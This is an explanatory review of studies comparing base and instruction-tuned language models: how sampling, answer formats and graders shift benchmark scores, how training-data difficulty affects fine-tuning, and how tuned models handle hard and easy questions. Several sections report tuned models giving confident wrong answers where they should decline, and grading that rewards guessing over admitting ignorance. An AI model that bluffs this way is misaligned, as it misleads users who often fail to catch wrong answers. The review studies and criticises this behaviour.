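The original method then measures the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two choices for each token of the final answer, and selects the attempt with the largest average gap. That average was 0.994 for the $64 answer and 0.029 for the "$60.00" answer. Munjal and colleagues kept only the branching step, because pass@20 counts any correct attempt and so doesn't require selecting one.

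They used ordinary sampling for the tuned models, at a temperature of 0.05. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. At a temperature of 1 the program picks the less likely token four times in ten, and at 0.05 about once in 3,300 times. *DoubtLess* (2026) gives 0.6 as the recommended temperature for Qwen3 when it reasons before answering, and at that temperature the program would pick the less likely token about one time in three. Twenty attempts at 0.05 may therefore be little better than one. Khandekar and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a worked example and a single attempt at each MedCalc-Bench question, and it scored 39.5 per cent. The tuned Llama3-70B scored 42.5 per cent with a worked example and 20 attempts.

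Wang and Zhou provide the comparison that Munjal and colleagues left for future work, because they used chain-of-thought decoding on both the base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B. With this method, the tuned model scored 66.5 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and the base model 45.7 per cent. The tuned model also led on GSM8K, by 38.2 to 25.1 per cent. But when it always chose the most likely token, the tuned model scored only 37.8 per cent on MultiArith, below the base model's score with chain-of-thought decoding. These scores are for one selected answer, not for any correct answer among 20, but they show that unequal sampling can reverse a result. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), a later version of the method, also improved models already tuned for reasoning.

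Tuned models can produce varied attempts at maths if the sampling allows it. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 200 Math-500 problems by 8.5 points by taking a form of majority vote over its answers. Voting could not have helped if the model's answers to each problem had all been the same. But on open-ended requests, almost all of the tuned model's 64 answers had the same meaning, while a base model of the same size gave varied ones.

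Even with the unequal sampling, the base models' GSM8K scores are evidence that they had most of the necessary ability before tuning. Kimi-K2's base model found the right answer to 98.9 per cent of the problems, which is unlikely to be due to lucky guesses because the answers can be any number. The evidence is weaker for longer problems. Wang and Zhou found that PaLM-2 could produce correct reasoning without examples when a task needed one or two steps, but began to struggle at three or more.

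### How answer formats and graders changed the scores

The tuned models' GSM8K scores have another problem. Without examples, the tuned Kimi-K2 solved 67.6 per cent of GSM8K's school problems, fewer than the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which is more than a thousand times smaller. Yet Kimi-K2 solved 94.2 per cent of the much harder problems in Math-500, so a failure of reasoning is very unlikely to explain its low GSM8K score.

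The answer format is the more likely cause. Munjal and colleagues told the tuned models to reply only in JSON, a structured text format, with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. Their prompt also asked for "the required score", which suits a clinical calculator better than a word problem. The base models could write freely, and a separate small model extracted the first final answer from their text. A tuned model that put "18 dollars a day" in the answer field might have lost the mark for a correct 18. Eight worked examples would have shown it what to write, which could explain why Kimi-K2's score jumped to 95.8 per cent. Confirming this would require checking the rejected answers, but it fits the scores better than the idea that a trillion-parameter model needs examples to do school arithmetic. A fairer test would let both versions answer in the same form, or optimise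 the prompt separately for each model.

JSON can also corrupt mathematical notation. Competition answers are usually in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which \frac begins a fraction. In JSON, \f is the code for a page break, so unless the model doubles the backslash, the grader may receive a page break followed by "rac". A tool that repairs malformed JSON, such as the one Munjal and colleagues used, would not necessarily catch this, because \f is valid in JSON.

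The researchers graded the same Math-500 answers with two programs to test how much the choice of grader mattered. Under the standard grader, Qwen3-14B's base model led its tuned version by 88.8 to 78.0 per cent, a gap of 10.8 points. Under Math-Verify, the scores were 85.2 and 84.4, a gap of 0.8. Qwen3-8B's gap fell from 12.4 points to zero, and Kimi-K2's tuned version went from 0.4 points ahead to 0.4 behind. When the researchers read some of the outputs, they found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct ¼ because the model used a different LaTeX command for fractions. Both programs rejected "C" where the key had "(C)".

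Tuning still helped the small models after the change of grader, though by less. The tuned Llama3-3B's lead over its base model shrank from 38.2 points to 30.6, and SmolLM-3B's from 14.2 to 11.6. These gains are stronger evidence for tuning than the large models' losses are against it, because the small base models had 20 different openings and still fell well behind.

### Clinical scores and lucky guesses

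Some of the MedCalc-Bench scores look like copying errors. SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B come from different developers, but their base versions have identical scores in six of the seven question categories and differ by two questions out of 240 in the other. Both base versions beat the base Llama3-70B by ten points, and both fell by more than 15 points with a worked example in the prompt, while every other base model improved. In all seven categories, the base Qwen3-8B's scores without examples match the base Qwen3-0.6B's scores with one example. These overlaps cast doubt on the two largest leads for base models and on one of the two leads for tuned models. The base model leads in four of the five remaining pairs.

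Those four leads depend heavily on questions that a model can get right by chance. Khandekar and colleagues divide the benchmark into 667 questions with equations and 380 with scoring rules. An equation usually gives a decimal, which is hard to guess even with the benchmark's 5 per cent tolerance. A scoring rule adds up points for things like age and symptoms, so the answer is a whole number, often a small one. If a score can take nine values, 20 random guesses will include the right one about 90 per cent of the time. Chain-of-thought decoding may do even better than random guessing, because it could make a model that answers at once start with a different digit on each attempt.

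The smallest base model's results fit this explanation. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B solved 93.3 per cent of the diagnosis questions, which use scoring rules, but 5 per cent of the date questions and 10 per cent of the drug dose questions. GPT-4, given a worked example and one attempt per question, had solved 53.3 per cent of the diagnosis questions.

When the percentages are converted back into numbers of questions, Kimi-K2's base model solved 501 of the equation questions and its tuned version 499. On the scoring rules, the base model solved 297 and the tuned version 235, which accounts for nearly all of the base model's six-point lead. Llama3-70B's base model solved 71 more questions than its tuned version, and 57 of them used scoring rules. But Qwen3-14B's base model kept a clear lead on equations, 483 to 437, though its 20 attempts were still more varied.

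Errors in the answer key may also help the more varied model. An automated audit in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers as likely errors. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 faults in the benchmark's calculators, including a misspelling of "liver disease" that left the points for that condition out of every affected patient's score on one index. A model that reliably gave the correct score would fail such a question every time, while one that gave 20 different scores might match the incorrect answer in the key.

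Recalling the formula is a large part of what the benchmark tests. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the calculator's specification to the prompt, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9 to 81.5 per cent. Munjal and colleagues' worked examples also show the formula. One example raised the base Kimi-K2's score by 13 points and the tuned version's by 5. The base Llama3-70B gained 10 points, while the tuned version lost 2. These results don't support the idea that tuned models depend more on examples.

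Munjal and colleagues also argue that tuned models rely more than base models on the wording of the prompt. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" raised the tuned Kimi-K2's score from 38.0 to 70.1 per cent. But they list the same base-model scores with and without that request, so they have no separate measurement of its effect on base models.

### What else differs between the two versions

Better sampling and grading would make the comparison fairer. But most released assistants have also had preference or reinforcement training, so the comparison would still not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

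The base models may also have been trained on some instruction data before any fine-tuning. Alibaba mixed what it called "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into the pretraining of Qwen2, an earlier generation of Qwen models. If it did the same for Qwen3, that may help explain why the base Qwen3-0.6B solved 86.5 per cent of GSM8K without examples, while the base Llama3-3B, five times its size, solved only 56.7 per cent.

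The small models' large gains on Math-500 also might not extend to unfamiliar kinds of problem. The 500 problems come from a collection whose other 12,000 are commonly used as training data, and tuning on those would give a model practice at the same kinds of problem.

### Rewritten competition problems

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of 279 of the collection's hardest problems in two ways to test how far models rely on familiar solutions. The simple rewrite, such as a change of numbers, kept the original method valid, while the hard rewrite changed as few words as possible but made that method fail. One problem asks for the chance that three presenters picked at random from ten people around a table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard version also requires the second presenter to sit between the first and third, which makes the answer 1/36.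 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

Tuned models score lower on the hard rewrites than on Math-500, with Kimi-K2 falling from 94.2 to 76.3 per cent. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning gives limited generalisation, but Math-500 includes easy problems, while the hard rewrites start from the most difficult ones and require more advanced methods. The 279 original problems are a fairer baseline. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3 per cent of the originals, 95.0 per cent of the simple rewrites and 78.5 per cent of the hard ones. Changing the numbers did not lower its score, so o1-mini had not merely memorised answers. In a sample of 20 of its errors on the hard rewrites, they attributed about 40 per cent to applying a memorised method where it no longer worked.

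One tuned model showed clear signs of memorisation. MetaMath-13B, tuned on reworded versions of public training problems, solved 32.3 per cent of the original problems from the training set and 5.2 per cent of those from the test set. On simple rewrites of the training problems, its score fell to 7.3 per cent.

Munjal and colleagues report the hard rewrites for tuned models only, so these results don't show that tuning makes models more fragile. Base models might fall just as far. The size of the drop also depends on the grader. The tuned Qwen3-14B drops 38 points from Math-500 with the standard grader and 16 with Math-Verify, while Kimi-K2 drops 18 and 24.

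Another comparison is only weak evidence that base models lose more accuracy than tuned ones when problems are made harder. *RIDE* (2025) made contest problems harder and reports a relative drop of 80 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, apparently a base model, and 23 per cent for the tuned Kimi-K2 on the same contest. But the two models lost a similar number of correct answers out of 30. Qwen went from five to one, and the far larger Kimi-K2 went from 22 to 17.

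## How errors change from easy to hard questions in tuned models

Munjal and colleagues counted every answer as either right or wrong. But a model can also leave a question unanswered, which usually harms a user less than a convincing error. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, September 2024), Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, a different group from LIMA's, counted the three outcomes separately and looked at how each changed as questions got harder. Tuned models gave more right answers than base models but also more wrong ones, including on questions that people find easy.

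### Five tasks and one scale of difficulty

The researchers tested three model families, in versions available by 2023. OpenAI's GPT family ranged from small GPT-3 models to GPT-4. Meta's LLaMA family included Llama 2 and its chat versions. BLOOM, from the open scientific collaboration BigScience, came in six sizes from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, each with a tuned counterpart called BLOOMZ.

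The five tasks were adding two numbers, solving anagrams, naming a town or city from geographical clues, answering multiple-choice science questions and reformatting information such as dates. To put these on one scale, the researchers surveyed people about how hard they expected various questions to be. For each task they then chose a measure that tracked those expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum, the number of letters in an anagram or the obscurity of a city. Difficulty in this study therefore means how hard people expect a question to be, which may differ from how hard it is for a neural network.

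On this scale, an addition sum is harder the more carries it takes. The sum 46 + 57 takes two carries, 4,658 + 5,767 takes four, and 46,584,658 + 57,675,767 takes eight. But 21,212,121 + 34,343,434 is as long as the last sum and takes none, so it counts as easy. Suppose a model handled each carry correctly 98 per cent of the time, independently, and made no other errors. It would get the first three sums right 96, 92 and 85 per cent of the time, and a sum with 40 carries 45 per cent of the time. Its errors would become more common as the sums got harder, as people expect, but it would still get some two-carry sums wrong. Someone without pen and paper would probably refuse to attempt the 40-carry sum. A model that always answers would get it wrong more than half the time, and its wrong answers would look much like the right one.

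### More right answers and more wrong ones

Accuracy alone hides this difference between refusing and guessing. If c, a and i are the percentages of correct, avoided and incorrect answers, they add up to 100, and the share of failures that are wrong answers is

i / (a + i)

A base model might get 20 per cent of questions right, avoid 60 per cent and get 20 per cent wrong. Its ratio of wrong answers to wrong and avoided ones combined is 20/80, or 25 per cent. If tuning changes the three figures to 50, 5 and 45, accuracy more than doubles, but the ratio rises to 45/50, or 90 per cent. An answer from either model has about an even chance of being right, but the tuned model gives far more answers, both right and wrong.

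Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that base models often avoided questions, while tuned models rarely did. For several tuned models, wrong answers made up more than 60 per cent of failures. "They are answering almost everything these days," José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told *Nature*, as quoted in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*. People tend to decline problems beyond their ability, but the models were no more likely to avoid questions as difficulty increased, according to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a release from his university, Universitat Politècnica de València.

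Accuracy fell as questions became harder, so human expectations of difficulty helped somewhat to predict it, but they could not identify a range of questions that was free of errors. No LLaMA model, tuned or not, reached 60 per cent accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty, once scores on the science questions were corrected for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. It came closest to an error-free range in science, where almost all its answers were correct up to medium difficulty.

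Tuning made the models less sensitive to wording. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways, and the tuned models' results varied less across these versions. But some variation remained at every difficulty level, and a wording that worked well for hard questions could produce errors on easy ones.

People did not reliably catch errors either. In a second survey, participants judged whether a model's output was correct, incorrect or a non-answer, or said they were unsure. Futurism reports that they misjudged accuracy between 10 and 40 per cent of the time. The most harmful mistake, accepting a wrong answer, was rare only on easy sums and across a wide range of anagrams, where checking is simple. On harder questions, participants often recognised the difficulty but still accepted a wrong answer.

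### What the comparison cannot separate

Successive GPT models differed in size, pretraining data, instruction tuning and human feedback, so their results cannot show which of these reduced avoidance. Llama 2 and its chat version allow a closer comparison because they have the same size and pretraining. But like most released assistants, the chat version had both instruction tuning and human-feedback training, and either could account for the difference.

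Comparing BLOOM with BLOOMZ comes closest to isolating the effect of instruction tuning, because BLOOMZ is BLOOM tuned on many tasks without human feedback. Both models were weak, though, and BLOOM's accuracy on addition problems barely tracked how hard they are for people. Among the untuned base models, larger ones gave more wrong answers and avoided fewer questions, so tuning cannot be the only cause of these changes.

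The word "avoidance" can also make base models sound more cautious than they were, because it covered any reply that failed to address the question, not only open admissions of ignorance. A base model that responds to a sum by writing three more sums counts as avoiding it. If tuning teaches the model to give a number instead, some of the numbers will be wrong even if its arithmetic has not changed. Part of the increase in wrong answers is therefore probably the kind of change in format that Kung and Peng saw. The increase still matters to users, because they can spot an irrelevant reply at once but may not spot a wrong number.

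### Objections to the study

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid pointed out that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023 and published it more than a year later. By then OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. He tried the paper's example prompts on an early version, o1-preview, and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

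Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia objected to the choice of tasks, saying that anagrams and additions are particularly hard for language models and that few people use them for such things. Since a token often contains several letters, an anagram that is easy for a person may require a model to work out spellings that its input doesn't show directly. Josep Curto, also of the Open University of Catalonia, noted that the people judging the answers were not experts. A doctor checking a clearance calculation might do better than a member of the public. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes research in which AI note-taking tools helped in medical settings only when professionals reviewed their output.

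Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues answered the complaint about old models with a separate document of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". In another set, drawn from the hardest 1 per cent of questions in each task, the two o1 models usually took from 50 to more than 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer, without ever responding that they could not solve the question. The researchers call these examples anecdotal and picked many of them to illustrate failure. The examples show that the newer models could fail in the old ways, but testing Haya Coll's claim that such failures had become less common would require counting them.

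### Training models to decline

Hernández-Orallo's suggested remedy was a threshold, so that a chatbot would say "I don't know" when a question was too challenging. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a wild guess has a better expected score than declining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects

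p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model should decline unless it is at least three times as likely to be right as wrong.

Avoidance can change a great deal with little effect on accuracy. In an article accompanying that paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. Counting both wrong answers and declined questions as failures, the share that were wrong answers fell from 99 per cent to 33 per cent. The two models differ in more than their training to decline, but the result makes it hard to argue that later training always pushes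 a model towards answering everything.

Training for reasoning, by contrast, seems to have made models worse at recognising when they should not answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, false premises or missing information. Training for reasoning reduced models' ability to abstain by 24 per cent on average, even in maths and science, and larger models were little better at it than smaller ones.

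A threshold also works only if a model can estimate its own chance of success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 mathematical conjectures and forecast its chance of solving each, but they had to cut the list to 87. The forecasts were useful for ranking the conjectures but badly wrong as probabilities. A ranking could help a mathematician choose what to try first, but a rule such as "decline below 75 per cent" needs reliable probabilities to put the cut-off in the right place. The model kept only conjectures it gave at least an even chance of solving, so the experiment did not test its forecasts for problems it thought it would probably fail, which it would most need to decline.

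### Easy questions that models must get right every time

An average score does not show whether a model has a safe range, because the score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. A model that gets 95 per cent of easy questions and 40 per cent of hard ones right scores 84 per cent on a test where 80 per cent of the questions are easy, but 51 per cent where 80 per cent are hard. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) addresses this problem by treating each benchmark as a distribution of difficulties, which shows which difficulty levels the benchmark barely covers.

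On some professional tests, recent models fail mainly on the questions a person might expect. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports almost perfect scores, with most errors on questions that required reasoning about conditional probabilities or involved scientific knowledge that is changing. But models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, so a user who checked one model's answer against another's could mistake a shared error for confirmation.

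*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, returns to easy questions. It uses text and images to pose problems that people can solve without special knowledge. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations in its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

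Researchers measured pass@1 and pass@4 for 18 models, along with a stricter score that requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the related questions in a family. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single attempt (pass@1) and got every family right at least once in four attempts (pass@4). But on the stricter score they averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent. The weakest model in the main comparison scored 18.6 per cent on this measure, although it too could solve nearly every family at least once.

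A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of answering each of four questions correctly would get all four right only 89 per cent of the time, so the best models' lower scores do not mean that they lack some basic ability in one family out of seven. They usually have the ability and sometimes fail to use it. These occasional failures are still a problem for anyone who wants to automate a task without checking each result. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment and found a cruder failure in repeated runs, where several models that were flawless on one run failed to complete the task at all on another.

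Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The exam's scores therefore do not measure error rates on easy questions in general, and a random sample of easy questions would probably produce higher scores. They selected the questions in May and June 2026 using models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so newer models may no longer make the errors the questions were chosen to catch. The exam also compares released models only with one another, not with their base versions, so it cannot show whether tuning caused the errors.

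Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the remaining errors, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' text-only tasks could not have revealed. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A longer chain of thought can correct an arithmetic mistake because all the digits are in the prompt, but if a model has misread the colour of a letter, reasoning from that mistake will not correct it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

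## Training on easy problems and training on hard ones

Developers who want a model to answer hard questions must decide how hard its training problems should be. Easy problems are cheaper to collect and more likely to have correct answers, but they may not prepare the model for harder ones. Hard problems are closer to the questions developers want the model to answer, but it may learn little from solutions far beyond its ability. Some researchers have reported good results with easy problems, others with medium or hard ones. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this disagreement comes from differences in how much training data the studies used and how strong their base models were.

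They split each of three datasets of worked solutions into thirds by solution length, treating longer solutions as harder. They tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, on each third separately. The table gives its accuracy on Math-500 after training on the two maths datasets, and on MMLU after training on the science dataset.

| Training data | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
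| OpenR1-Math | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

Training on medium problems clearly worked best in OpenR1-Math, and training on hard ones clearly worked worst in OpenScience. The 2.7-point spread in OpenMath is about 13 problems out of 500, so it could be chance. The amount of data alone cannot explain the differences in the table. Each third of the OpenMath sample had about 67,000 solutions, twice as many as a third of OpenR1-Math, yet training on its harder problems did not give better results. However, the thirds are relative to each dataset, so the "easy" third of one may contain longer solutions than the "easy" third of another.

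### More data favours harder problems

Liu and colleagues put the problems on one scale by sorting OpenMath's 3.2 million solutions into seven length ranges, the shortest under 1,000 tokens and the longest 16,000 to 20,000. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 128,000 examples from each range and averaged each model's accuracy across three maths tests.

For a fixed number of examples, the gain from tuning rose as the training problems got harder, peaked and then fell. With more examples, the peak moved towards harder problems, while the gains from easy problems levelled off sooner. The larger model benefited from a wider range of difficulties. A simpler experiment on OpenR1-Math showed the same pattern. Removing the longest tenth of the solutions helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large, while removing the shortest tenth helped only when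 it was large.

However, the number of weight updates also grew with the number of examples. The models saw each example once, in batches of 64, so 1,000 examples produced 16 updates and 128,000 produced 2,000. Learning from hard solutions may require more updates rather than more examples, which the researchers could have checked by repeating a small set many times. Equal numbers of examples also contained very different amounts of text. A thousand of the longest solutions contain at least 16 million tokens, while a thousand of the shortest contain less than one million.

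### Problems built from a set number of operations

Real problems differ in topic and quality as well as difficulty. To control for this, Liu and colleagues used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems. It draws a graph showing which quantities depend on which others, describes the graph in English and works out the answer one operation at a time. In one problem, a travel backpack holds 7 calculators, a multi-day pack holds 8 times as many, and a rucksack holds 22 times as many hole punchers as the other two bags combined hold calculators. The program keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so the steps are 8 × 7 = 10, 10 + 7 = 17 and 22 × 17 = 6. The text also includes irrelevant quantities. Adding operations makes a problem harder without changing its style.

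Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 2,000 problems at each level from 2 to 8 operations to familiarize it with the format. They then tuned copies of this model on problems of a single difficulty. Their most detailed comparison covers copies trained on problems with 6, 10 or 14 operations, using 5,000 or 10,000 problems each. They tested every copy on 50 new problems at each level from 2 to 20 operations and compared its scores with those of the model it was copied from.

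Training on six-operation problems improved answers to easy problems but worsened answers to hard ones, and the average score fell. Training on too few 14-operation problems worsened answers at every difficulty level, including 14 operations. With more data, training on hard problems began to improve answers to hard problems, while training on easy ones still gave limited gains.

The training loss had levelled off in every case, so Liu and colleagues rule out stopping too early as the explanation. They conclude that the model trained on very hard problems had fitted its examples without learning to solve new problems of the same kind, and had lost some of its earlier ability. When they started from a weaker model, trained only on problems with two to six operations, the best training difficulty was lower. Whether a ten-operation problem is too hard or too easy therefore depends on what the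 model can already do.

### The generalisation and extrapolation gaps

Liu and colleagues explain these results with two gaps. Write R̂ for the average loss on the training examples, R_train for the expected loss on new problems of the same kind, and R_test for the expected loss on the test problems. Then

R_test = R̂ + (R_train − R̂) + (R_test − R_train)

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which is large if the model fits its training examples but does badly on similar ones. The second is the extrapolation gap, which is large if the test problems differ from the training problems in ways the model cannot handle. The model trained on six operations had a large extrapolation gap, while the one trained on 14 operations with little data had a large generalisation gap.

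Some invented numbers show how this could make the best difficulty depend on the amount of data. Suppose the generalisation gap is larger for harder problems but shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, while the extrapolation gap is smaller for harder problems and stays constant as examples are added. Each cell is the sum of the two gaps.

| Examples | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
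| 1,000 | 4 + 20 = 24 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 60 + 4 = 64 |
| 4,000 | 2 + 20 = 22 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 30 + 4 = 34 |
| 64,000 | 0.5 + 20 = 20.5 | 2.5 + 10 = 12.5 | 7.5 + 4 = 11.5 |

The smallest total moves from easy problems to medium and then to hard ones.

Liu and colleagues support this account with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

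R_test ≤ R̂ + C × √[(KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)] + C × TV

Here the losses are averages over the randomness in training, C is the largest possible loss and n is the number of examples. KL measures how much the probability distribution over the model's weights after tuning differs from the one after pretraining. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap.

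The square-root term limits the generalisation gap and shrinks as n grows if KL stays the same. The TV term limits the extrapolation gap and does not depend on n. The theorem therefore supports how the two gaps in the table change with the amount of data, but not how they change with difficulty, because it does not imply that harder problems increase KL. Liu and colleagues describe that step as their interpretation.

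TV is also a poor measure of extrapolation in the paper's experiment. The test problems are spread evenly over 19 levels, and each training set covers one of them, so TV is 18/19 whether the model trains on 6, 10 or 14 operations. The bound therefore has the same extrapolation term for all three models, although they extrapolated very differently. The evidence for the two-gap explanation comes from the experiment, and the theorem adds little.

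Dynamic fine-tuning, a variant that gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, provides some further support. This weighting reduces the influence of the hardest parts of a solution. On iGSM, dynamic fine-tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning when the problems were hard and scarce, but worse when there was plenty of data.

### Whether longer solutions mean harder problems

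Liu and colleagues give good evidence that OpenMath problems with longer solutions tend to be harder. A 72-billion-parameter model, given 32 attempts at each problem, succeeded less often on those with longer solutions. The researchers also repeated the main experiment with two other measures of difficulty, the base model's loss on the solution and the larger model's failure rate. With both, the best difficulty for training again rose with the amount of data. Measured by failure rate, the best training problems shifted from those the larger model failed less than a quarter of the time to those it failed between a quarter and half of the time, so this much stronger model usually solved even the harder ones.

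Length is less reliable in other subjects. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models. They used item response theory, which examiners use to compare test questions. In their version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

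The predicted chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty and 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher. Longer reference answers went with harder questions in MATH, the source of Math-500 (a correlation of 0.56), but with slightly easier ones in MMLU-Pro, a tougher version of MMLU (−0.28). Liu and colleagues measured long worked solutions rather than reference answers, but the reversal is still a reason for caution about their science results.

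When a model writes the solutions, their length may also reflect how familiar the problem is. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch to write out the steps of a search algorithm for solving mazes. They measured each maze's difficulty by the number of steps the algorithm needed. The length of the model's working tracked difficulty on mazes like those it had trained on, but not on very different ones. On grids with no walls, the model found a valid path only 5 times in 100 and sometimes wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

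The length of solutions could also affect training, separately from their difficulty. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, compared training on single hard problems with training on pairs of easy ones whose combined solutions were about as long. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American maths competition, after either kind of training. Some of what Liu and colleagues attribute to difficulty may therefore be an effect of length. iGSM does not separate the two, because its solutions get longer with every operation.

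### Easy examples and hard tests

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that easy examples did almost as much as hard ones to improve answers to hard questions. They mainly used the base model Llama-2-70B, and either put eight to ten examples in the prompt or trained on 160. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and measured success by

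(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after it has seen easy examples, hard examples or none. If a model scored 30 per cent with no examples, 57 with easy ones and 60 with hard ones, the result would be (57 − 30)/(60 − 30), or 90 per cent. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70 and 100 per cent.

Under this measure, easy examples get credit for anything that both kinds of example teach, including the answer format. If 20 of the 30 points in that illustration came from learning the format, easy examples would have supplied only seven of the other ten. Hase and colleagues tried trivially simple examples in the right format and found that difficulty still mattered, so format was not the whole explanation. They think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and they do not claim to have taught it new skills.

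Hase and colleagues' result fits Liu and colleagues' account fairly well, since 160 examples is a small training set and training on easy problems should work well with little data. Both groups found that the benefit depends on how far the training problems are from the test problems. On college science questions, Hase and colleagues' measure fell from 74 per cent with eighth-grade examples (about age 13) to 57 per cent with third-grade examples (about age 8).

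Kordi and colleagues were more pessimistic. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training usually helped most at neighbouring levels, and could leave a model worse than before at distant ones. Training on the hardest questions in BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, made models worse at easy ones.

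The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy problems with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared each with no further training. If neither kind helps much, training on easy problems can work nearly as well as training on hard ones and still be of little use. Kordi and colleagues also started with instruction-tuned models, which probably had less to gain from training in how to use their existing knowledge.

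Easy examples have a practical advantage too, because people label them more accurately. In a simulation by Hase and colleagues, training on easy examples with 10 per cent of their labels wrong led to better answers on hard questions than training on hard examples with 20 per cent wrong.

### A thousand hard problems

Two studies from early 2025 got large gains from small sets of hard problems, which seems to contradict the finding that easy problems work better when the training set is small. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and removed any that either of two Qwen models had solved. They chose 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 50.0 per cent of AIME 2024 after training on this set, 36.7 per cent after 1,000 random questions and 53.3 per cent after all 59,000.

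Selecting questions only for difficulty worked less well. Training on the 1,000 questions with the longest solutions led to a score of 90.4 per cent on Math-500, compared with 93.0 per cent for the chosen set. The solutions came from a Google model and did not all have to be right. An automated grader judged only 53.6 per cent of those in the chosen set correct.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, isolated the effect of difficulty better. They trained the same Qwen model on 500 easy competition problems, 500 harder ones or 500 from past AIME papers, with solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on AIME problems did best, scoring 51.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and 91.2 per cent on Math-500. The choice of problems changed the AIME score by 16 points. Past AIME problems are also more similar to those in a new AIME paper, but that explains less of the lead on Math-500.

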